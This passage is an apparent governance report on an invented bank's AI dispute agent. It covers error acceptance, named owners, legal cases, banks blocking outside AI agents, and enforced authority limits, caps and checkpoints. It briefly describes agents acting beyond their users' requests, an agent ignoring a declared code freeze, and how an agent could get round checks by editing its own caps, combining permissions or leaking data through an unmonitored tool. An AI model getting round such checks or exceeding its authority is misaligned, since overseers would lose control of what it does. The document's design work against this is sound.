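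Her budget for redress should be separate from her operating budget. Otherwise every wrong denial her staff find will make her department look more expensive, which gives her a reason not to search for them. Finally, she should sign an acceptance with a maximum error rate and an expiry date. Without a maximum, she has agreed to any number of errors. The expiry date ensures that she has to decide again, since an open-ended approval can remain in force after everyone who remembers the reasons for it has left.

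A short acceptance for the invented agent, with an invented owner, might read:

> **Acceptance of residual error: debit-card dispute agent, version 3**
>
> Ruth Calder, head of card disputes, accepts that this version will make some wrong decisions when it acts alone within the attached authority limits. Out of 20,000 claims a month, she accepts at most 450 wrong payments (2.25%) and 250 wrong denials (1.25%). Reviewers outside her department will estimate both numbers every month from random samples. If either estimate exceeds its maximum, or the reviewers deliver no estimate, employees will approve every decision of that type until Ms Calder signs a new acceptance. She may restrict or stop the agent at any time without anyone else's consent. The bank will correct every wrong denial it finds and repay the customer's resulting losses. Ms Calder controls $60,000 a month for this, and the bank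 will pay any valid amount above that. This acceptance runs from 4 January to 30 June 2027, after which the agent will stop deciding claims alone unless she renews it.

The maximums are somewhat higher than the expected 400 and 200 because estimates from samples vary by chance. If she set them at exactly 400 and 200, an unchanged agent would exceed each one in about half of all months. The redress budget covers 250 wrong denials at $240 each, which is the disputed $120 plus an assumed $120 of further losses.

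A bank's lawyers may reasonably object to an executive signing a prediction of 200 wrong denials a month, since a customer's lawyer could read it out in court. Signing doesn't make any of those denials lawful or take away a customer's rights. But the bank already knows its error rate from its own reviews, so leaving the document unsigned would not hide that rate. If the lawyers conclude that the expected denials are indefensible, the owner should refuse to sign, and the agent should not deny claims on its own.

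Three other people need to know about the errors but should not own them. The builder, an employee or a vendor, makes the agent and fixes its faults. They know the system best but also have the most to gain from its approval. The independent risk reviewer tests the builder's figures and challenges the proposed maximums. If the reviewer also accepted the errors, nobody independent would be left to object. The auditor later checks whether everyone did what they had agreed to do, including whether the owner acted when an estimate exceeded its maximum. An auditor who had helped make that decision would be auditing their own work.

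### How ownership fails

Firms often make a committee responsible for an AI system. Technology, legal, compliance and operations each send a member, and each member can reasonably believe that another has examined the difficult part. The committee approves the agent, but no individual has agreed to 200 wrong denials. A committee that meets monthly is also poorly suited to stopping an agent that decides 28 claims an hour. It can still advise, provided that one person signs the approval.

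A bank can also name the wrong person. Damle (2025), in *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?*, warns against leaving AI oversight to the technology department, because the risks also concern legal, privacy and compliance staff. A chief technology officer can switch off the dispute agent, but may know little about the requirements a denial letter must meet and usually has no staff who can decide claims by hand.

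In other firms the owner has the right title but cannot stop the agent. She receives a monthly report, while only the vendor or an engineering team can stop it, and they take instructions from somebody else. Knight Capital's chief executive signed an annual certificate about the firm's controls while its technology staff had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router. A bank can test for this weakness by asking the owner to stop the agent during normal operations and recording whom she has to call.

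The last failure is to assume that the vendor will cover the loss. A contract may entitle the bank to compensation from its vendor, but the customer's claim is still against the bank. Vendors also commonly limit what they will pay, often to a multiple of their fees, and a wrong denial may not count as a defect under the contract. Supervisors, including MAS, also regard the bank as responsible. The FCA has consistently told firms that they cannot outsource responsibility to technology vendors or language models, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

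### Named managers in the UK

The UK already requires financial firms to assign responsibilities to individuals. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms must designate senior managers for activities that involve AI, and each manager must maintain a statement of responsibilities, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager personally only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

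Whether a senior manager is liable for an agent's wrong decision therefore depends on what the manager knew and did. The regime wouldn't apply to the invented bank's US business, but a record like Ruth Calder's acceptance would help a UK manager, provided that the manager also read the monthly estimates. Signing and then paying no attention for six months would probably count against the manager.

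It is less clear how much a manager must do about AI in particular. On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in financial services, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). Legal experts made similar calls that month, concerned that gaps in the rules could leave managers answerable for AI failings (Davidson, 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*).

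In March the FCA promised to share examples of good and poor practice, and on 19 October it published them in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the material contains 20 brief case studies and also covers tools supplied by third parties or embedded in other systems. The need for these examples had grown, because 86% of firms now use AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to a new survey by the FCA and the Bank of England reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

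The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). They need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what their staff propose. The FCA will also expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. Compliance, risk and audit staff should have the expertise to question the use of AI and the authority to intervene.

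National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports the FCA's finding that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, employees had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and the arrangements firms added later still left gaps in accountability.

The FCA created no new rules or expectations with these examples, and critics have found them thin. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, objected in November that they shed little light on what the regulator expects. The complaint has some force on the committee's question about assurance. The phrase "reasonable steps" does not specify how many denials a manager's reviewers should sample, or what error rate should lead her to stop an agent. The FCA has a fair reason not to name one rate, since an error rate that is tolerable in a drafting tool could be disastrous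 in credit decisions. But it would still help a manager to know what evidence another manager held and whether the FCA thought it sufficient.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

There is still little law on companies' responsibility for the answers their AI systems give customers. The best-known decision concerns a claim against Air Canada for a small sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights for about C$1,630 and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

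In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

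The decision rests on negligent misrepresentation, so it does not make a company liable for every error its software makes. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless and that it was reasonable to rely on the answer. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court. Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not decide whether better evidence or well-drafted terms could have protected the airline. Even so, a bank that blamed its dispute agent for a misleading denial letter would be making much the same argument, and would have little reason to expect a better result.

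The case also shows how a customer can end up paying for an error. Air Canada discovered the error quickly. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. But Air Canada did not refund the difference in fares. It says it offered a C$200 coupon, and Moffatt waited another year for the tribunal's order. An accountable owner with a budget for redress could have paid the claim on the day the employee admitted the mistake.

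### Outside agents at US banks

In *Moffatt*, the company that profited from the chatbot also controlled it. In October 2026 large US banks faced a case where responsibility was harder to assign, because the AI assistants involved belonged to neither the bank nor the customer. Some customers had given their banking passwords to assistants such as Meta's Muse, launched in September, so that the assistants could log in and manage their money. If such an assistant makes a payment the customer didn't intend, the loss could fall on the customer, the bank or the assistant's provider.

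The banks responded by blocking the agents or by assigning the loss in advance. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes what four firms did between 13 and 20 October. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab do not allow outside agents to log in with a customer's credentials. Wells Fargo rewrote its terms instead of blocking agents outright. From 24 November, its customers use agents at their own risk, and every transaction an agent starts counts as authorised. The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), uses milder wording: requests through an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you." JPMorgan will introduce similar terms on 1 January 2027, so a customer whose agent gets past its block may also bear the loss.

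The banks argue mainly that they cannot control an agent that logs in with a customer's password, because their systems cannot tell it from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America has restricted agents while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers (2026). In the terms used for the dispute agent, it is withholding authority until somebody owns the residual error.

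Public reports so far support caution about what AI agents could do, but they contain little evidence of harm. Axios, citing unnamed people, reported that some agents had tried to do things their users had not asked for. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money as a result, and Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said it had not seen rogue ones on its systems. Schwab's chief executive said the company blocks attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

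Critics charge that the banks are protecting their deposits. US checking accounts pay an average of about 0.1% interest, and an agent could move idle money into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The Paypers cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which estimates that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. Lenders have told regulators that agents could move these deposits. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, for moving customers' cash.

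Both motives can be real, since the same block keeps out a faulty agent and one that has found a better savings rate. The banks still allow approved services to read balances, so a customer can ask an agent where to put the money and then move it personally. This weakens the charge only slightly, because few people will do every month what an agent would do automatically. If banks still refuse to let agents move money once those agents can identify themselves and work within limits that the bank enforces, the security argument will be much harder to believe.

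Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but the law is unsettled. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access and had not yet told the bank to stop that person. The drafters had people in mind, so it is uncertain how the rule applies to an assistant that a customer allowed to view an account but not to spend from it. Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that Regulation E lets banks shift liability to customers who share a password. The new terms may not settle the matter, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect litigation.

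The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's October 2024 federal rule on open banking might have supplied part of the answer. It required banks to share account data with third parties that customers had authorised, but a court blocked enforcement. The bureau is now reconsidering the rule, including who may act as a customer's representative. In the UK, the FCA plans to work with firms and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, but has not yet published one.

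The invented bank's dispute agent will encounter this uncertainty in its ordinary work. Suppose a customer reports a $120 purchase she never made, and the transaction record shows that her AI assistant made it with her card details. Two expert reviewers could disagree about whether the bank owes her the money, so the bank can't simply count the agent's decision as right or wrong. Until the law is clearer, Ruth Calder should exclude these claims from her acceptance and have the agent pass them to an employee. She should also count them, because if they become common, the 3% will apply to a shrinking share of the bank's disputes.

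## Setting limits on what the system may do

Ruth Calder accepted the dispute agent's errors only while it acts within "the attached authority limits", but she has not written them yet. An authority limit is an enforced bound on which actions the system may take, for what amounts, how often and for whom. Without these limits, her acceptance would cover 450 wrong payments a month of any size, to any account.

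The person writing the limits lists every action the agent could take, sorts the list by how hard each action is to undo, then marks each action as permitted or prohibited and caps the permitted ones.

### Sorting the agent's actions

A bank can draw up its own list, but an examiner or business partner would then have to learn a new vocabulary for every agent. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a common vocabulary. Hsu formerly led the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency, and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors the project.

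The draft describes each agent on four axes. One is the autonomy tier, which records how much the agent does without a person and who takes over when it cannot continue. At the lowest two of the five tiers, the agent assists and recommends. At the third it acts with approval, and at the highest two it acts alone. A fourth-tier agent hands difficult cases to a person, while a fifth-tier agent must put itself into a tested safe state.

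The next axis is the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. It covers the kind of work, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate uses in finance, including dispute resolution in retail banking. The remaining axes are the action class, meaning what the agent may do, and the control envelope, meaning the credentials, caps, approvals and logs that contain the agent.

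A bank that fills in all four makes a narrow, testable claim that the agent works reliably at this tier, in this domain, for these actions and under these controls. If reviewers measured the agent's 97% accuracy on debit-card disputes, that figure is not evidence of its accuracy on credit-card disputes, which follow different rules.

An authority limit relies most on the action classes. The draft has twelve, from reading a file to creating new agents. The table applies them to the invented dispute agent. The classes and the table's third column follow Hsu and colleagues.

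| Action class | The dispute agent's action | How hard to undo | Ruth Calder's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Open the claim and the account history | Nothing to undo | Permitted for customers with an open claim |
| A2 Analyse | Compare the claim with the transaction record | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
| A3 Draft | Write a decision letter without sending it | Fully reversible | Permitted |
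| A4 Recommend or route | Pass the claim to an employee | Fully reversible | Permitted, no cap |
| A5 Write internally | Add notes to the case file | Reversible | Permitted |
| A6 Commit internally | Close the claim | Partly reversible | Permitted after a credit or a denial letter |
| A7 Communicate externally | Send the decision letter | Hard to reverse | Permitted to the claimant only, with a cap on denials |
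| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Give a provisional credit | Partly reversible | Permitted with caps |
| A9 Move funds | Make a credit final, or send money elsewhere | Irreversible | Final credits permitted with caps; other transfers prohibited |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | Prohibited |
| A11 Change access | Raise its own caps | Irreversible, and adds to risk | Prohibited |
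| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or lend it credentials | Adds to risk | Prohibited |

This ordering ranks risk differently from the stages of autonomy. Hsu and colleagues point out that, on this axis alone, an agent that reads files without supervision is less risky than a tool that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) links the new risks of agents to their access to sensitive data and their ability to make changes, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. According to Mondaq, IMDA's framework for agentic AI lists reversibility among the factors an organisation should weigh, along with error tolerance, access to sensitive data and task complexity.

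Reversibility isn't the only thing that matters when setting limits, however. In the third column, a final credit is harder to undo than a denial letter, but a wrong denial does the customer more harm. A refusal to pay also barely shows up in the twelve classes, because it produces only a letter and a closed file. A bank that capped only the actions near the bottom of the table would leave denials unlimited. The draft has a separate field for an agent's impact on customers, where a bank should record the harm from wrong denials. Calder's table caps denials for the same reason.

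Some actions are also hard to classify. Calder treats a provisional credit as a bounded transaction and a final credit as a movement of funds, but another bank might put both in the same class. Hsu and colleagues expect such borderline cases to take up committee time. They have not yet tested whether two institutions would describe the same agent the same way.

The draft calls for an explicit list of prohibited actions as well as permitted ones. An action on neither list is usually one that nobody considered, so having both helps a reviewer spot the gap. Testers can also attempt each prohibited action to check that it fails. The ban on delegation addresses a less obvious risk, that agents could combine their permissions. If one agent retrieves account data, another prepares a transfer and a third submits it, together they can move money even though no single agent has permission to do the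 whole job.

### Caps on amounts and frequency

Hsu and colleagues include caps on value, volume and velocity among the 55 controls in their catalogue, but they leave each institution and its regulators to set the figures. Calder can start from what the agent does on an ordinary day, when it decides 672 claims, credits about 538 for a total of about $64,500, and denies about 134.

| Cap | Limit | Ordinary level | Fault it guards against |
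|---|---|---|---|
| Credit per claim | $500 | $120 | One very large mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point |
| Credits per customer | $1,000 in 90 days | One claim | A customer repeating a claim that worked |
| Credits per hour | $6,000 | About $2,700 | A fault that makes the agent pay much faster |
| Credits per day | $80,000 | About $64,500 | A smaller increase that lasts for hours |
| Denials per day | 180 | About 134 | A fault that refuses valid claims |

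Assume that the bank also receives 1,000 claims a month above $500, in addition to the agent's 20,000, and that employees decide them.

The limit must also state what happens when the agent reaches a cap. If a claim exceeds the cap per claim or per customer, an employee decides it. When the agent reaches an hourly or daily cap, it keeps reading files and drafting letters, but every further action of the capped type waits for an employee until Calder restores the permission. The cap does not reset automatically at midnight, because a fault could then start again each morning.

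A limit on a running total can be exceeded when software processes several claims at once. Suppose the agent has credited $79,900 today, which leaves $100 under its limit, and two claims for $100 arrive together. If both are checked against the total before either is paid, both will pass. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) presents a control system for agents in financial markets that addresses this problem. The system reserves an amount and confirms the reservation before it gives final authorisation, and afterwards it reconciles what happened with what it authorised. Reserving $100 for the first claim would leave nothing for the second.

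US share brokers have had to enforce caps like these for more than a decade. In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule it later enforced against Knight Capital. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, whether individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker sets the thresholds, but must generally keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control.

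The SEC's rule therefore already contains most of Calder's caps: per action, per customer, over a short period and in total. It also requires the broker to block an order that breaches a threshold, which Knight's $2 million account limit could not do. The rule is a weaker precedent for denials, because software can check an order's size against a number but cannot determine that way whether a customer really made a $120 purchase. A cap on denials limits only their number, so a breach can show that something has changed but not which letters are wrong.

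### Enforcing the limits outside the model

Writing these limits into the agent's instructions is useful because the agent would probably comply nearly every time, but a separate control has to block the forbidden requests it still makes. The model processes an instruction as text, alongside all its other input, including documents that a fraudster may have written. The freeze that Jason Lemkin declared at Replit was an instruction of this kind, and it didn't protect his database.

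An agent's access is what its tools and passwords let it do, and its authority is what the bank has decided it may do. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) similarly distinguishes among an agent's competence, the actions its tools make available, and the effects the surrounding system will permit. A more competent model or a new tool does not by itself justify more authority.

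An AI agent can easily end up with more access than it is authorized to use. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose policy allows it only to read data but whose login also lets it change data. Under their scheme, the bank's claim about what the agent is permitted to do is false even if the agent has never changed anything.

Engineers can limit what the agent is able to do by narrowing its credentials. The invented bank's main system has a general function that posts money to any account, and the dispute agent should have no login for it. Engineers can instead give the agent a "credit claim" function, which takes a claim number and an amount and looks up the claimant's account itself. Because the agent never supplies an account number, a forged merchant document cannot make it send the money to someone else.

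A separate program, the checking service, then receives each request from the agent, compares it with the limits and the running totals, and either passes it to the payment system or refuses it. The payment system accepts requests only from the checking service, so the agent cannot bypass it. Calder decides the limits, and engineers who don't work on the agent change the settings.

The service should refuse by default, both when an action is not on the permitted list and when it cannot read a running total or look up a claim. At Citigroup, software that could not find the value of an order showed a warning that the trader could override. The drawback of refusing by default is that a fault in the checking service also stops the agent. This is tolerable for the dispute agent because the bank normally has 10 business days to decide a claim. It would be harder to accept for a system that has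 to approve card payments within milliseconds.

An agent can also use an approval for the wrong action. For example, an employee may approve a $120 credit on one claim, and the agent may then request $420 or name a different claim. *CAVA* (2026) describes a design that converts each action to a standard form, computes a fingerprint from it and attaches the approval to that fingerprint. If the amount changes, the fingerprint changes too, and the approval no longer applies. The design also labels each check according to whether it can block an action or only observe it. A bank should insist on this label, because a log that only records credits after payment can look like a limit on a diagram.

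### Singapore's SAFR white paper

MAS, working with financial institutions and technology firms, published a fuller design for such a checking service on 3 July 2026. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) came out of the BuildFin.ai initiative, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). "Runtime" is when software acts, as opposed to when it is tested beforehand. SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution.

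Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the agent's proposal passes through the checkpoint in a structured record called the governance envelope, which contains what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for the decision. For the dispute agent, the envelope might contain a request to credit $120 on a numbered claim because the merchant has no proof of purchase.

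The checkpoint first confirms that the request comes from a registered agent. It then retrieves the relevant rules from a controls repository, where the institution keeps its own policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and any instructions from the customer. A component called the disposition engine compares the request with these rules and chooses one of four outcomes:

- It executes the action automatically. A $120 credit within all of Calder's caps would go through.
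- It denies the action, as it would if the agent tried to raise its own cap.
- It escalates the action to a person. An employee would receive a $620 claim together with the envelope, and would decide it.
- It lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring, an outcome called "observe" that Fintech News Singapore explains. This would suit a credit within the caps for a customer who has already made two claims this month.

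Finally, the checkpoint writes the decision to an audit log that accepts new entries but shows any tampering with old ones. The log should help the bank meet its burden of proof under Regulation E, because it preserves the reason and evidence for each denial as they stood at the time. However, the agent supplies the reason in the envelope. The checkpoint can verify the amount and the claim number, but if the agent has misread the merchant's reply, the log will contain the same error.

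Lawyers differ on how much weight banks should give the white paper. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate what either might contain. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it anyway, because MAS's earlier AI frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry and now shape its conversations with firms. The second reading seems safer for a bank in Singapore, since MAS plans to consult on agentic AI in 2027 and already has this design available. Firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury operations, wealth management and client engagement, but the law firms don't report how many wrong actions it has stopped.

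### A ceiling that good results cannot raise

If the agent does well for six months, Calder may want to let it credit more than $500. Her acceptance should therefore also fix a ceiling, which is the most authority a system can ever hold under a given approval, whatever its record. Zhang and Zhang state the rule in one line:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of two sets, which is whatever belongs to both. Suppose the ceiling allows denial letters and credits of up to $500, and someone proposes letting the agent issue credits of up to $800 and write to merchants. The active authority is then only credits of up to $500. The agent may not write to merchants, which the ceiling doesn't allow, or send denial letters, which the proposal doesn't include. Anyone can reduce the agent's authority at any time. Expanding it within the ceiling requires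 evidence, and raising the ceiling requires a new approval.

The ceiling has to be independent of the agent's results because the agent helps to produce them. A customer who believes a wrong denial letter doesn't complain, so the decision looks correct in the bank's records. An agent could earn an excellent record this way without anyone intending to deceive the bank. Zhang and Zhang would let an agent's record influence how much of the ceiling the agent uses. If the record is misleading, the agent can at most reach a limit the bank has already accepted.

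They also prove that the agent's effects stay within the ceiling. The proof is a chain of sets, in which ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left also belongs to the set on the right:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

Active authority stays within the ceiling because it is an intersection with the ceiling. The checker admits only requests whose effects fall within active authority. If it correctly predicts what each action will do, the actual effects stay within the requested effects, so every effect of an admitted action is inside the ceiling. If the checker also handles every action that matters, effects can arise only from admitted actions.

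The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work. Each of them can fail in an ordinary bank.

The proof assumes that the checker handles every protected action. A forgotten overnight program that accepts credits directly from the agent would bypass the checker, and the proof wouldn't apply to those credits.

**The checker needs accurate information about an action's effects.** Zhang and Zhang construct a case where it lacks this. A coding agent may edit files and run tests, but may not use the network. Its software then loads a new network tool without notifying the checker. When the agent next runs a test, the output goes to an outside server. The checker receives only a request to run a test and correctly allows it, so each repetition sends out more data. The dispute agent could have the same problem if a vendor changed "credit claim" so that it also refunded a $35 overdraft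 fee. The bank would then pay $155 when the checker had approved only $120.

**The agent cannot alter the checker.** If the agent can edit the file that contains the $500 cap, the cap does not limit it. Calder's table prohibits such edits, but the prohibition depends on how well the two systems' logins are separated.

Zhang and Zhang also require any authority that the agent delegates to another agent to stay within a ceiling. Calder avoids the need for this limit by prohibiting delegation.

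Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem limits only the kinds of effect an agent can have. A mistaken $120 credit to the right account is within the ceiling, and so is a wrong denial. Two permitted actions can also cause harm together. The agent is allowed to read the files of two customers with open claims and to write to both, so it could put one customer's details in the other's letter. The theorem does not limit the number of actions either. A thousand wrong credits of $500 would each be within the ceiling, so the bank still needs caps on totals. Zhang and Zhang do not claim to have tested the model on deployed systems, and they offer no general method for choosing the ceiling. They warn that a high ceiling protects little and a low one interrupts useful work.

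A bank with many agents can't negotiate a ceiling for each of them by hand. Hsu and colleagues cite a report by the US bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, Eliza. They propose that such a platform should have its own ceiling, which software enforces for every agent built on it. A bank could then test one claim instead of thousands, namely that no agent on the platform can get past the ceiling. A single agent that did so would disprove the claim. But one defect in the platform would undermine the limits on every agent at once.

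### Exposure before the agent stops

A limit on single actions doesn't tell the owner how much money a fault could cost before somebody stops it. Multiplying the number of wrong decisions during the fault by their average amount gives this exposure:

exposure before stop = wrong actions per hour × average amount × (detection time + stopping time)

Suppose a faulty update makes the dispute agent take every second case from a list of claims the bank has already paid, and pay them again. Half of its 28 decisions an hour are then wrong payments of $120 each, which costs $1,680 an hour. If the fault begins on a Friday evening, and employees notice it 72 hours later and need two more hours to stop the agent, the exposure is $1,680 × 74 = $124,320. If they noticed the fault after six hours and stopped the agent in one more, it would be $1,680 × 7 = $11,760.

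Calder's caps would not have helped. Each repeat payment is well below $500, and a customer who receives $120 twice is well below $1,000. The agent handles 14 new claims an hour and rightly credits about 11 of them. Including repeats, it pays out about $3,000 an hour, half the hourly cap. Over a full day it pays about $72,600, which is more than the usual $64,500 but less than the $80,000 cap. She can't lower the daily cap much without stopping the agent on busy days.

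She can, however, cap repeat credits, which are normally rare. The agent seldom has a good reason to credit the same claim twice, although it may need to correct an amount. A daily cap of $600 would allow five average corrections. The faulty update would reach that cap in about 20 minutes, and the agent could then make no more repeat credits until Calder had looked into the problem.

| Arrangement | Wrong payments before the stop |
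|---|---|
| 72 hours to detect, 2 to stop | $124,320 |
| The same, with a daily cap of $80,000 on all credits | $124,320 |
| 6 hours to detect, 1 to stop | $11,760 |
| 72 hours to detect, 2 to stop, with a daily cap of $600 on repeat credits | $600 |

The broad cap is useful against faster faults. If the update also made the agent work through the old list ten times as fast, the repeat payments would exceed $1.2 million in 74 hours. The $80,000 cap would halt all credits after about four and a half hours, and the hourly cap of $6,000 would halt them after about 20 minutes.

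A cap on denials works well because denials, like repeat credits, are a minority of decisions. If a fault turned half the agent's decisions into wrong denials, the agent would reach the cap of 180 denials in less than 11 hours, after sending about 150 wrong letters. Without the cap, it would send 1,036 wrong letters in 74 hours.

The formula doesn't count all the harm. While the agent is paying old claims again, 14 new claims an hour go undecided, so more than 1,000 customers would be waiting by the end, each with a legal deadline. The bank may recover some of the money, but only by asking customers to return it. The formula also assumes a steady rate, but a fraudster who discovers a weakness will use it more every hour, and a single payment can be far larger than the $120 average. When a claim is wrongly denied, the customer loses more than the amount in dispute.

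Detection and stopping times are also guesses until the bank has tested them. Stopping time runs until the last wrong action, so it includes the time any queued payments take to go out after someone switches the agent off.

### When limits send work back to people

Every limit leaves some claims for employees to handle, so a manager may reasonably ask why the bank bought the agent. The Paypers describes this difficulty in money-laundering investigations, where too much human review undermines the gains from automation and too little oversight creates problems of accountability. The usual answer is to make human involvement proportionate to risk, and the exposure formula can help a bank apply this to a particular limit.

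Suppose Calder considers lowering the cap per claim from $500 to $200. Of the agent's 20,000 monthly claims, 3,000 exceed $200, and these average $300. If an employee spends 20 minutes on each, the work will take 1,000 hours a month and cost $40,000 at $40 an hour. With the lower cap, the repeat-payment fault would cost $1,050 an hour instead of $1,680, assuming it affected the remaining claims in the same proportion. Over 74 hours, the bank would save about $46,600. The lower cap would therefore pay for itself only if such a fault happened at least about once every five weeks.

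Faster detection and stopping would save more than $112,000 per fault without sending any extra claims to employees. The cap on repeat credits would save even more and affect at most a few claims a day. The objection is therefore strong against a low cap on ordinary payments but weak against most of the table. Settling a dispute never requires the agent to file a report with a regulator or create another agent, so prohibiting those actions creates no extra work.

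Denials are harder to judge. If employees had to approve all 4,000 each month, they would need about 1,330 hours, at a cost of roughly $53,000. Even catching all 200 wrong denials would prevent only about $48,000 of losses, at $240 each. A bank can't decide whether to honour valid claims on cost alone, because it owes customers the money. But a narrower rule might prevent more losses than it costs. Suppose half of the wrong denials are among the 800 cases in which the merchant sent no documents. Employees could review those for less than $11,000 a month and might prevent $24,000 of losses. The saving depends on whether they notice the errors when seven out of every eight denials they review are correct.

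## Testing whether human approval catches errors

Reviewing the 800 denials without merchant documents would prevent more in losses than it costs only if employees caught more than about 44% of the wrong denials. A bank that has never measured what share of errors its employees catch can't tell whether the review is worth paying for.

Ruth Calder's acceptance also depends on the unknown share of wrong denials that employees catch. If wrong denials exceed her maximum of 250 a month, employees must approve every denial. Suppose wrong denials have risen to 260. Employees would let 104 through if they caught 60% of them, and 208 if they caught 20%. In either case, the bank could truthfully report that a person had approved every denial.

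### Why people stop checking

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the work left for human operators once machines control an industrial process. It cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Operators also monitor a machine poorly if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise click an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

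Researchers call this decline in checking automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a system's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Bainbridge also identified a problem that extra effort cannot remove. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Meanwhile, the operator's skill fades from lack of use.

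An employee who reviews disputed payments is better placed to catch errors than Bainbridge's operators, because the file stays on the screen and the legal deadline is days away. But 97 of every 100 proposals she sees are correct, and the agent produces 28 an hour. One employee on duty would have about two minutes for each, but a careful review takes 20. The bank would need nine or ten people working at all times to review every proposal carefully, so the staff rota may already show whether that is possible.

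Adding approval requests can therefore make reviewers worse at checking the important ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a control that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is likely to keep clicking "approve" and can miss a malicious action. These numbers are illustrative, not experimental, but they fit Bainbridge's account.

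### What recent studies found

People supervising agents miss errors, although few studies have measured a catch rate directly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants worked with an agent that operated a computer for them. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together produced a wrong result in one of nine attempts at one task, five of ten at another and ten of twelve at the hardest. The groups were small, and the results reflect the agent's ability as well as the person's attention.

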